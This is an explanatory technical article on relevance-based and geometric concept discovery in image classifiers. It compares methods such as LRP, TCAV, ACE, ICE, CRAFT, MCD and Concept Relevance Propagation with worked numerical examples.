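# Relevance-based concept discovery in image classifiers: finding the concepts a prediction depends on

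## What is a concept inside an image classifier, and when does a prediction depend on it?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "police van". Hidden layers of neurons sit between the pixels and the scores. For a given image, each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. Activations tend to follow visual patterns, so that one neuron's activation rises when the image contains fur and another's rises when it contains a wheel. A concept is a recurring pattern of this kind in a hidden layer, whether or not people have a word for it. Concept discovery is the search for concepts in a trained network without a prepared list.

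The older way to explain a classifier is a heatmap, which shows where the influential pixels are in an image but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates age from portraits. For three people of very different ages, the heatmap highlights the eye region, but the concepts differ. They are large irides and round eyes for a child of three to seven, more visible white of the eye for an adult of 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles around the eyes for someone over 60.

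A hidden layer holds far more patterns than any single prediction uses, so a concept discovery method has to select among them. Geometric methods use only the arrangement of the activations, grouping similar ones or factorising them into a few components. Relevance-based methods select patterns by how much each contributes to the score being explained. Comparing the two approaches requires a definition of "concept" that covers both, and a definition of "contributes".

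### Cutting the classifier in two

Almost every method starts by splitting the classifier $f$ in two at one hidden layer. The first part, $h$, maps an image $x$ to that layer's activations, and the second part, $g$, maps those activations to class scores, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) describe a family of earlier methods using this split in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. These methods leave both parts unchanged because the aim is to explain the existing network.

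In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, $h(x)$ is a block of numbers with height $H$, width $W$ and depth $F$. Each of the $F$ slices, called a channel, contains one filter's output across the image positions. The $F$ numbers at a single position, one from each channel, form that position's feature vector. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last hidden layer has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels for an image of standard size. One image therefore gives 49 feature vectors, each describing roughly one patch, and 500 images of a class give 24,500.

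At this last layer, $g$ simply averages the feature vectors over all positions and takes a weighted sum, so the score of a class is $w \cdot \phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the averaged feature vector, $w$ holds one weight per channel for that class, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Cutting the network at an earlier layer leaves convolutions and nonlinear steps inside $g$, which makes contributions harder to define. It also changes which concepts there are to find. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) associates earlier layers with textures and edges, and deeper ones with localised, meaningful parts.

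### Four ways to define a concept

Nobody has a settled formal definition of a concept, as Fel and colleagues point out. Most methods do share one assumption, that a concept is a linear structure in the space of feature vectors, a space with one axis per channel. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, order the options from the most constrained to the most general. A layer with only three channels is enough to show them:

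1. A single channel. The only candidates are the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
2. An orthogonal direction. A concept can combine channels, as (0.6, 0.8, 0) does, but every other concept must stand at a right angle to it, as (−0.8, 0.6, 0) does. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, gives concepts of this kind.
3. Any direction. Now (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0) can both be concepts, although the angle between them is only about 53 degrees.
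4. A subspace of several dimensions. A concept can be the whole plane of combinations of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Defining concepts as channels is convenient because the network supplies the full list. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) treats a concept as whatever information activates one neuron, but acknowledges that in intermediate layers such concepts rarely match features people can interpret. Vielhaben and colleagues do not require concepts to be orthogonal, because nothing in training makes a network store related things, such as the parts of an animal, in orthogonal directions. They let a concept have several dimensions because one pattern may vary in more than one way. For the last hidden layer, where only linear operations follow, they argue that subspaces are the most general structure that $g$ can separate. Earlier in the network, curved structures might matter too, and none of the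 four definitions would cover them.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) combine these definitions in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. Their concepts are subspaces of several dimensions at right angles to one another, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly.

A layer with 2,048 channels has 2,048 single-channel concepts but infinitely many directions, so a method that treats directions as concepts needs a criterion for choosing among them. Possible criteria include the variance of the activations along a direction and the direction's contribution to the classifier's score, which requires an attribution method to measure.

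### Dividing a score among neurons

An attribution method divides the output score among the network's inputs or hidden neurons. The share assigned to a pixel, neuron or concept is called its relevance. Relevance is positive when it indicates evidence for the class and negative when it indicates evidence against it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the score at the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. The basic rule is

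$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_{h} w_{hj}} \, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from it to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to $j$. The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ fed into neuron $j$ when the network processed the image. The rule splits $R_j$ among the inputs of $j$ in proportion to those products.

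In a toy network that scores "basketball", a hidden layer has a grass channel with activation 2 and a ball channel with activation 1. Two neurons above it, A and B, are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has no biases.

- A receives 1 × grass + 2 × ball = 2 + 2 = 4.
- B receives 2 × grass − 1 × ball = 4 − 1 = 3.
- The score is 2 × A − 1 × B = 8 − 3 = 5.

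We now work backwards from the score. A contributed 8 points and B contributed −3 to the total of 5, so these are their relevances. Grass and ball contributed equally to A, so each receives half of A's relevance, which is 4. Their shares of B are 4/3 and −1/3, so from B's relevance of −3, grass receives −4 and ball receives +1. In total, grass has relevance 4 − 4 = 0 and ball has relevance 4 + 1 = 5.

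The relevances sum to 5 at every layer: 5 at the output, 8 − 3 in the middle, and 0 + 5 below. This property is called conservation, or completeness in some papers. It lets us read relevances as parts of the score, but it guarantees little on its own. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that splits relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. Here, that rule would give A about 3.6 and B about 1.4. These still sum to 5, but B would count as evidence for basketball even though it lowers the score.

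The denominator in the basic rule can come close to zero, so a common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small stabilising term to it. Another variant, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Biases absorb some of the relevance, so conservation holds only approximately.

Gradient times input, another attribution method that recurs in work on concepts, multiplies each activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that it gives the same result as LRP-ε in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided the stabilising term is negligible.

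Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the model's score with respect to each pixel along a path, usually a straight line, from a reference image to the actual one. It then multiplies each pixel's average slope by the change in that pixel's value. The resulting relevances add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images.

An input's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the score when that input is added, with all inputs added one at a time in random order. Computing it exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ inputs, so in practice people estimate it by sampling.

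The toy network is small enough to run all of them by hand:

| Method | Grass | Ball | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference: no grass, no ball | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value, reference: no grass, no ball | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference: ball without grass | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values for grass differ because they come from different comparisons. Near the actual input, a little more or less grass doesn't change the score, because its effects through A and B cancel. Removing the grass altogether makes the input to B −1, so B outputs zero, the effects no longer cancel, and the score drops from 5 to 4. Grass alone gives a score of 0, so grass adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, and the Shapley value is the average, 0.5. If the reference already contains the ball, the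 only difference to explain is the 1 point that grass adds, so grass gets all of it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that many disagreements between methods come from choices such as the reference. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Relevance-based concept discovery has the same problem, since changing the attribution method can change which concepts it finds.

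Gradient times input conserves the toy network's score, even though the network is not linear. According to Chormai and colleagues, it is enough for the score to scale in proportion when all inputs scale together, as it does in a ReLU network without biases. The survey is therefore too strict in limiting conservation to linear functions.

### Strong activation without influence

Chormai and colleagues break down one network's evidence for "basketball" into four parts: the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. If many of the photographs show courts in parks, a layer of the network could encode grass strongly and consistently even though the basketball score doesn't depend on it. Methods that use only activations would easily find grass and might present it as one of the main concepts of the class.

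Suppose $g$ is linear and the averaged feature vector has 6 units along a grass direction and 1 along a ball direction, at right angles to it. If the basketball weights are 0 for grass and 3 for ball, with no bias, the score is 3. Keeping only the grass component preserves 36/37 of the vector's squared length, about 97%, but reduces the score to 0. The score stays at 3 if only the ball component is kept, although that component accounts for just 3% of the squared length.

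Vielhaben and colleagues measure a concept's presence and its relevance separately. They split each feature vector into one part per concept, $\phi = \sum_l \phi^l$, with a final part for anything outside the concepts. The length of $\phi^l$ measures how strongly concept $l$ is present. The product $r^l = \phi^l \cdot w$ is its relevance to the class, and the relevances of all the parts sum to the score minus the bias.

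Computing the two quantities at every image position gives an activation map and a relevance map for each concept. Over test images from ten classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, activation maps and the positive parts of relevance maps had a mean correlation of 0.45 in a ResNet-50. The authors treat this as a sanity check, since relevance should be higher where a concept is present. The correlation is fairly loose, even though the concepts came from a method designed to be faithful to the model. In their police van example, the part of feature space outside all the concepts is slightly active but has no positive relevance.

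*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) gives each concept two directions. The decoding direction detects the concept, since its product with a feature vector indicates whether the concept is present at that vector's position. The encoding direction is the one along which the network encodes the concept, and moving a feature vector along it shows how the prediction responds. A decoding direction that detects grass well is not evidence that the prediction responds to grass.

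Dependence can also mean something stronger than a nonzero share of the score. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, test whether concepts are sufficient by inserting the top-ranked ones and measuring how much performance returns, and whether they are necessary by deleting them and measuring how much is lost. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines both ideas exactly. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction as long as they stay unchanged. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose change is enough to alter the prediction. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no concept can be removed without losing that property. Checking the guarantee takes a lot of computation because it has to hold for every combination of presence and absence among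 the other concepts, and 20 other concepts have more than a million combinations.

Relevance-based attribution works best for concepts that are in the image. A prediction can also depend on the absence of a pattern that would lower the score if it appeared. Under the basic LRP rule, a neuron with activation 0 always has relevance 0, so the attribution for that image doesn't show this dependence. *What is Missing?* (2026) finds that standard attribution overlooks most evidence of this kind, and recovers it by computing attributions for the same output on images that contain the pattern.

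### Where relevance can enter

Methods differ in the point at which they bring in relevance, and this largely determines which mistakes they can avoid.

The most common approach is to find the concepts first and score them afterwards. Fel and colleagues show that three well-known methods, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, all extract concepts from the activations of one class and then estimate how much each concept matters to the output. They also show that the scoring step is a form of attribution, applied to concepts instead of pixels. Vielhaben and colleagues also find concepts first, using sparse subspace clustering, which groups feature vectors that lie in a common subspace. They use the weights of $g$ only later, to compute relevance and to decide how many concepts to keep. Scoring afterwards can rank grass last, but it cannot separate a component that mixes grass with court markings, or recover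 a ball direction that the extraction step left out because that direction accounted for too little of the activation.

A method can instead use relevance to choose among existing neurons. Achtibat and colleagues' Concept Relevance Propagation treats each channel as a concept and ranks a layer's channels by their relevance to the prediction being explained. It illustrates each channel with the images where that channel was most relevant, rather than most active, because Achtibat and colleagues found that highly active channels are not always useful to the model. The method needs no extraction step that could introduce errors, but its definition of a concept is the narrowest of the four. A pattern spread over ten channels never appears as one candidate, and a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated patterns, appears as a single concept.

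The third possibility is to put relevance into the objective that finds the concepts. Chormai and colleagues do this in two methods, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) and disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which search for subspaces with high relevance rather than the high-variance subspaces that PCA finds. They argue that methods that maximise statistics of activations may extract directions "to which the model is mostly invariant". With their objective, grass adds nothing if its relevance is zero, however large its activations are. However, the attribution method has to run on every training image before the search begins, and its assumptions affect which concepts are found as well as how they are ranked.

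Some hybrid methods include the network's output in their objective without computing relevance. Bhusal and colleagues keep the geometric goal of reconstructing the activations and add a penalty when the reconstruction changes the predictions of $g$. Doumanoglou and colleagues cluster feature vectors and favour directions for which an uncertain detection coincides with an uncertain prediction. The upper part of the network influences which concepts both methods find, but they can still select a concept because it helps describe the activations.

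## How do methods based only on the geometry of activations find concepts?

Geometric methods search the activations for concepts without using the class score, which comes in only afterwards, to rank the results.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, in which a person chooses a concept, such as stripes, and provides example images of it. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of those images from the activations of random ones, and its weights give a direction for "stripes" in the hidden layer. TCAV then shifts the activations of each zebra image slightly along that direction and counts how often the zebra score rises. If it rises for 80 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of the rise doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount gets the maximum of 1. The paper left finding concepts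 automatically to future work.

### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automated the procedure with a method called ACE. ACE cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, for a total of about 7,250. It stretches each segment to the network's input size and records the activations in a late layer. K-means then groups segments with similar activations by assigning each one to the nearest of several cluster centres and adjusting the centres until they stop moving. ACE discards segments far from their centre and ranks the remaining clusters by TCAV score.

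This procedure selects concepts by how frequently a pattern appears. In police van images, for example, Ghorbani and colleagues expect asphalt to form a cluster because it appears in almost every image, and grass to drop out if it appears in only one. The low importance of asphalt emerges only at the ranking step. The ranking can still be informative. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of 50 training images the authors inspected contained a jersey. Removing the five top-ranked concepts from test images made Inception-V3 misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

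Stretched segments look unlike anything the network saw in training. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, avoid them by working directly on feature vectors. Their method, ICE, stacks the feature vectors of a class into a matrix $V$, with one row per image position and one column per channel, and approximates it as

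$$V \approx SP$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept direction, and each row of $S$ holds the amounts of the concepts at one position. With ten concepts, ten numbers replace the 2,048 activations at each position of a ResNet-50's last layer. PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are two ways to find $S$ and $P$. NMF allows no negative entries in either matrix, so concepts can add up but not cancel. K-means is also a factorisation of this kind, in which each position belongs to exactly one concept.

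Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods in two ways. They first fed each method's reconstructed activations through the rest of the network. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close and k-means did worst, but even PCA and NMF lost 2 to 5% of the accuracy with 30 or more concepts. They then showed 157 people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, people chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA (guessing would give 20%). NMF's lead over PCA held in all three of their set-ups, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant in only one. They argue that people did worse with PCA because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the negative entries in PCA's directions may not represent anything the network detects.

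A third method, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), runs NMF on square crops of the images. It uses crops because modern training already exposes networks to them. It selects images by the class the network predicts, not by the correct label, so the sample includes the network's mistakes. In one such mistake, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the moon a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

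CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to understand into narrower ones. It takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged them. Machine learning experts and laypeople were shown a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one. Both groups picked the narrower one about three times in four.

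For the ranking, CRAFT replaces TCAV with total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and observes how much the class score $Y$ varies:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is all the other multipliers. The numerator is the average variance in the score when only $M_i$ varies and the other multipliers are held fixed, so it includes the concept's interactions with others. If the score is $3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. A score of $-3M_1 + M_2$ gives the same indices, so the indices don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. On more than 100,000 images,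 deleting concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the class score faster than deleting them in TCAV order. Sobol indices improve only the ranking, because the factorisation has already fixed the list of candidates.

### Grouping by shared subspace

ICE and CRAFT represent each concept as a single direction, and ACE represents it as a cluster centre. Neither represents a highly varied pattern well, such as jerseys in many colours. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff therefore let a concept be a subspace of several dimensions, both in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) and in their 2023 method, MCD. Both methods use an algorithm that Elhamifar and Vidal developed in *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012) for problems such as sorting photographs of faces by person when the lighting changes.

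The algorithm tries to write each feature vector as a combination of the others. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, it solves, for each $i$,

$$\min_{c_i} \|c_i\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_i = \Phi c_i, \quad c_{ii} = 0$$

The vector $c_i$ lists how much of every other feature vector goes into $\phi_i$. The condition $c_{ii} = 0$ prevents $\phi_i$ from being written as a copy of itself. Usually infinitely many combinations work, and the algorithm looks for one that uses few vectors. A vector in a two-dimensional subspace needs only two others from that subspace, so a sparse combination tends to stay inside it. Finding the combination with the fewest vectors takes too much computation in general, so Elhamifar and Vidal minimise $\|c_i\|_1$, the sum of the absolute coefficients, which also leaves most of them at zero. They prove that this selects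 only vectors from the same subspace as $\phi_i$ under certain conditions on how the subspaces and the data are arranged.

A small example shows the difference from k-means. Suppose a layer has three channels and we have five feature vectors from basketball photographs:

- three from jerseys of different colours: (1, 0, 0), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 8, 0)
- two from the gym floor, one faint and one strong: (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 9)

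The jersey vectors lie in a plane and the floor vectors lie on a line. But the faint floor vector is 1.4 away from the first jersey vector and 8 away from the other floor vector. The best two-cluster k-means solution groups the faint floor vector with the jersey vectors and leaves the strong floor vector in a cluster by itself.

We can also try to build each vector from the others. The first jersey vector equals 0.25 × (4, 4, 0) − 0.125 × (0, 8, 0). A floor vector would not help here, because it adds a third-channel value that only the other floor vector could cancel. The faint floor vector is one ninth of the strong one, and no jersey vector helps to build it. The nonzero coefficients therefore link jersey vectors to each other and floor vectors to each other, regardless of the distances between vectors.

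The second step turns these coefficients into clusters. The strength of the link between vectors $i$ and $j$ is $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$, which measures how much each contributes to building the other. In the example, the second jersey equals 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 8, 0), so the first jersey has coefficient 4 in the second. The second has coefficient 0.25 in the first, so their link has strength 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Every link between a jersey and a floor vector has strength zero. Spectral clustering treats the vectors as the nodes of a network and divides it where the links are weakest.

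The third step applies PCA to each cluster separately and keeps the leading directions, using a standard heuristic to choose how many. The concept is the subspace these directions span, and new images can be compared with it without the original cluster members.

Real feature vectors are noisy and numerous, so SSCCD and MCD use a version of the algorithm that tolerates small errors and scales to large samples. They also discard outliers by coefficient size, using a cut-off at the 75th percentile, and then solve again for the rest. Vielhaben and colleagues chose this cut-off empirically, so their method still relies partly on heuristics for discarding data, though they criticise ACE for using them.

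For basketball images in VGG16, an older convolutional network, SSCCD found concepts that looked like shirts, heads, the ball and the gym floor or wall. Plain PCA missed the ball and produced less coherent concepts. The two methods did about equally well on golden retrievers, which vary less between photographs, although PCA used two directions for the nose. These are visual judgements on a few classes, but they fit the argument for giving each concept several dimensions.

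### Attaching relevance to finished concepts

None of those three steps uses the class score. SSCCD uses it afterwards, to compute how relevant each concept is to a prediction. For a new image, it measures the angle between each position's feature vector and a concept's subspace, where a small angle means the concept is present. Positions whose angle is below the median for the concept's own cluster form a mask, which SSCCD enlarges to the size of the image. An attribution method such as Integrated Gradients then assigns each pixel a relevance to the class score, and the concept's relevance is the sum over the pixels inside its mask.

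For police vans in VGG16, Vielhaben and colleagues report these average relevances:

| Concept | Average relevance |
| --- | --- |
| Livery | 8.0 |
| Windows | 7.8 |
| Tyres and underbody | 3.7 |
| Street | 0.5 |
| Buildings | 0.3 |

Two of the five concepts are scenery. The clustering found them because they are consistent patterns in the activations, and only the attribution showed that they barely affect the prediction.

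A mask also assigns a concept all the relevance in its region. If the mask for windows covers some of the lettering on the van, the window concept receives relevance that belongs to the lettering. Each concept has its own threshold, so masks can overlap, and the same pixel can be counted twice.

MCD splits the feature vector itself into one component per concept and multiplies each by the class's weight vector $w$, so it needs neither masks at this step nor a separate attribution method. However, it gives exact relevances only for a layer followed entirely by linear operations.

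MCD's concepts need not be at right angles, and when they are not, the relevance of one concept depends on which others are in the set. Take a feature vector (1, 1) and class weights (4, 0), which give a score of 4. If the only concept is the direction (1, 0), the remainder lies along (0, 1), and the concept receives all 4 points. If we add a second concept, (0.6, 0.8), the feature vector becomes 0.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8), so the first concept receives 1 point and the second receives 3. The score, the image and the first concept have not changed. Completeness guarantees the total, but the shares still depend on how many concepts the user asks for.

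MCD's activation maps have a correlation of 0.45 with the positive parts of its relevance maps, so a straight-line fit from one to the other would explain only about a fifth of the variation. An activation map is therefore a poor guide to where a concept matters for the prediction.

### The completeness score

How many concepts are enough? Vielhaben and colleagues answer with a score that measures how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover:

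$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

The vector $w^\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to every concept. The concepts cover every direction that can affect the class score if $\eta$ is 1, and none of them if $\eta$ is 0.

Suppose a layer has four channels and the basketball class has weights $w = (2, 1, 0, 2)$, so $|w|^2 = 4 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 9$. The jersey concept is the plane spanned by the first two channels. The part of $w$ outside this plane is (0, 0, 0, 2), whose squared length is 4, so $\eta = 1 - 4/9 \approx 0.56$. Adding a floor concept along the third channel leaves $\eta$ at 0.56, because the class's weight on that channel is 0. Adding a ball concept along the fourth channel raises $\eta$ to 1.

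The score describes the weights, not any particular image. A photograph with the averaged feature vector (1, 0, 5, 3) has a class score of 2 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 8. The jersey plane contributes only 2 of those 8 points, or 25%, even though it accounts for 56% of the squared weights.

In their main experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues choose the number of concepts for each class so that $\eta$ reaches 0.5. MCD is therefore not purely geometric, because the classifier's weights determine how many subspaces it uses. But it still finds those subspaces from the activations alone, so the weights cannot shift a subspace towards directions that matter more, as they could in a method such as DRSA that searches for relevant subspaces directly.

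The number of concepts needed to reach 0.5 varied greatly with the clustering method, on average over ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50 with an updated training procedure:

| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| ICE with PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

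Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that ICE needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, which matters to a person who has to look at them all. But PCA reaches the same coverage with fewer total dimensions than MCD, about 147 against 212, so MCD's advantage is that it groups its directions into a short list of concepts. All three methods do much better than chance, since 212 random directions in a layer with 2,048 channels would cover only about 10% of the squared weights.

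The score also depends heavily on the network. With five concepts for the "beach wagon" class, it was 0.89 in a ResNet-50 with the original training and 0.49 in one with the updated training. A fixed target of 0.5 can therefore lead to very different numbers of concepts in two networks with the same architecture.

### Removing concepts from images

Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter to the network by removing them from images of ten ImageNet classes, including zebras and police vans. They assigned each position in an image to the concept most active there, erased the concepts' regions one at a time from most to least relevant, and filled each gap with a standard algorithm that extends the surrounding picture into it. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels erased, because methods that erase bigger regions would otherwise have an unfair advantage. If the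 concepts and their ranking reflect what the network uses, accuracy should fall quickly.

Accuracy would fall most steeply if a single concept covered the whole object, but that concept would add nothing to an ordinary heatmap. This nearly happened with the two methods that force concepts to be orthogonal, ICE with PCA and a variant of MCD that rotates its subspaces to right angles. Accuracy dropped after the first concept and then levelled off, so each method had detected only one relevant concept. In a golden retriever image, neither separated the head from the fur. Among the other methods, accuracy fell fastest for MCD with sparse subspace clustering, ahead of MCD with k-means and ACE.

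A two-channel example illustrates the likely effect of orthogonality. Suppose the head of a dog gives the feature vector (3, 1), the fur gives (1, 3), and the class weights are (1, 1). Each vector then contributes 4 points to the class score. If the first concept is the direction they share, (1, 1), the second must be (1, −1), which is the difference between head and fur. This difference has zero relevance under the class weights, so the whole score is assigned to the first concept. If (3, 1) and (1, 3) were separate concepts, each would receive its own share. Parts of one animal probably produce similar feature vectors, so a method that requires orthogonal concepts tends to merge them.

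I would not extend this result to every orthogonal method, because the experiment didn't include DRSA, which also keeps its subspaces orthogonal but chooses them by relevance. It also left out ICE with NMF, the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend, whose directions need not be orthogonal. ACE has no relevance scores for individual images, so its concepts were ranked by their TCAV scores for the whole class, which puts it at a disadvantage. Vielhaben and colleagues, who used a similar test in the SSCCD paper, list further weaknesses: results may depend strongly on how the algorithm fills the gaps in the images, networks behave unreliably on heavily altered images, and the test cannot separate the quality of the concepts from the quality of the relevance scores.

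### Concepts that people can tell apart

The MCD paper put faithfulness to the network ahead of readability and did not test whether people understand the concepts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 41 people an image with one region highlighted and asking which of five concepts the region belonged to. People chose correctly 31% of the time with MCD and 43% with ACE. They often recognised individual MCD concepts, but struggled to tell the concepts of a class apart because they looked so alike.

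Their own method, HU-MCD, reached 70%. It keeps MCD's sparse subspace clustering, PCA bases and way of dividing the score, but clusters different inputs. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects and their parts, first cuts each image into segments. The classifier then processes each segment with masked convolutions, which carry the segment's outline through the layers and drop activations that depend only on pixels outside it. This avoids the stretching and filling that distort ACE's segments. HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, so this number no longer depends on the classifier's weights.

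HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues deleted concepts from images in order of relevance. When they inserted the concepts into a blank image, its lead over MCD was smaller and sometimes disappeared. HU-MCD's concepts were clearer without being less faithful on these tests. However, they come partly from outside the classifier, because the segmentation model learned from outlines that people had annotated. A pattern without a clear outline, such as a faint texture across the whole image, may never become a candidate.

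*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with phrases that a language model generates for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model that accepts text finds the image segments that match each phrase, and ConEx keeps phrases whose segments appear often enough and cover enough of the object. The concept's direction is the difference between the average activations of 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. ConEx then multiplies a map of where the concept is present by a map of its relevance from LRP. This hybrid method is arguably closer to TCAV with an automatic supply of examples than to clustering. It cannot discover a pattern that the language model didn't name, even if the prediction depends strongly on it.

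Within those limits, ConEx performs well. In a study where 58 people did the same kind of matching task, they chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. ACE scored much higher here than in the HU-MCD study, so such percentages depend on the set-up, but MCD came last in both studies.

The gap was narrower when Elisha and colleagues removed concepts from 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged a ResNet-50's performance during the removal. ConEx scored 8.7, MCD 9.6, ACE 10.8 and ICE 11.3, where lower is better. MCD's concepts also did better than those of ACE and ICE in this other group's test, even though people found MCD's the hardest to tell apart.

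## How can relevance be traced through a single channel?

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), developed by Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as a concept and traces how much of a class score passed through it and which pixels that relevance came from. Ordinary LRP also computes the relevance of every hidden neuron on its way to the pixels, but it combines all the channels' contributions in a single heatmap, while CRP keeps them separate. If an LRP heatmap is bright around a dog's eye, the evidence there could have come from a channel for eyes, a channel for fur, or both.

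### From the class score to one channel's heatmap

CRP takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network, choose a class such as "dog", and start with the score of that class alone.
2. Pass the relevance backwards with LRP until it reaches the hidden layer of interest.
3. In that layer, set the relevance of every channel to zero except the chosen one.
4. Continue with LRP from there to the pixels.

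The only change to the LRP rule is a factor that acts as a switch:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ in layer $l$ passes down to neuron $i$. The set $\theta$ contains the choices made in higher layers, such as the class "dog", and $\theta_l$ contains the channels to keep in layer $l$. $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 for neurons in a kept channel and 0 for all others. Keeping two channels in the same layer adds their relevance, while keeping one channel in each of two layers leaves only the relevance that passes through both.

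Suppose an image has three pixels, on a dog's eye, cheek and back, and a layer has two channels with one neuron each. There are no biases.

- The fur channel receives 1 from each pixel, so its activation is 3. Its weight for "dog" is 2, so its relevance is 6.
- The eye channel receives 4 from the eye pixel, 0 from the cheek and −1 from the back, so its activation is also 3. Its weight for "dog" is 1, so its relevance is 3.

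To get the fur channel's map, we set the eye channel's relevance to zero and split the 6 points equally among the three pixels. To get the eye channel's map, we set the fur channel's relevance to zero instead. The eye pixel then receives 4/3 of the 3 points, which is 4, and the back receives −1/3 of them, which is −1.

| | Eye pixel | Cheek pixel | Back pixel | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
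| Fur channel's map | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Eye channel's map | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The ordinary heatmap is brightest at the eye, although fur contributes twice as much to the score. Achtibat and colleagues found the same pattern in a real photograph of a dog. The fur channel was more relevant than the eye channel, but its relevance was spread over so many pixels that the concentrated patch on the eye stood out more.

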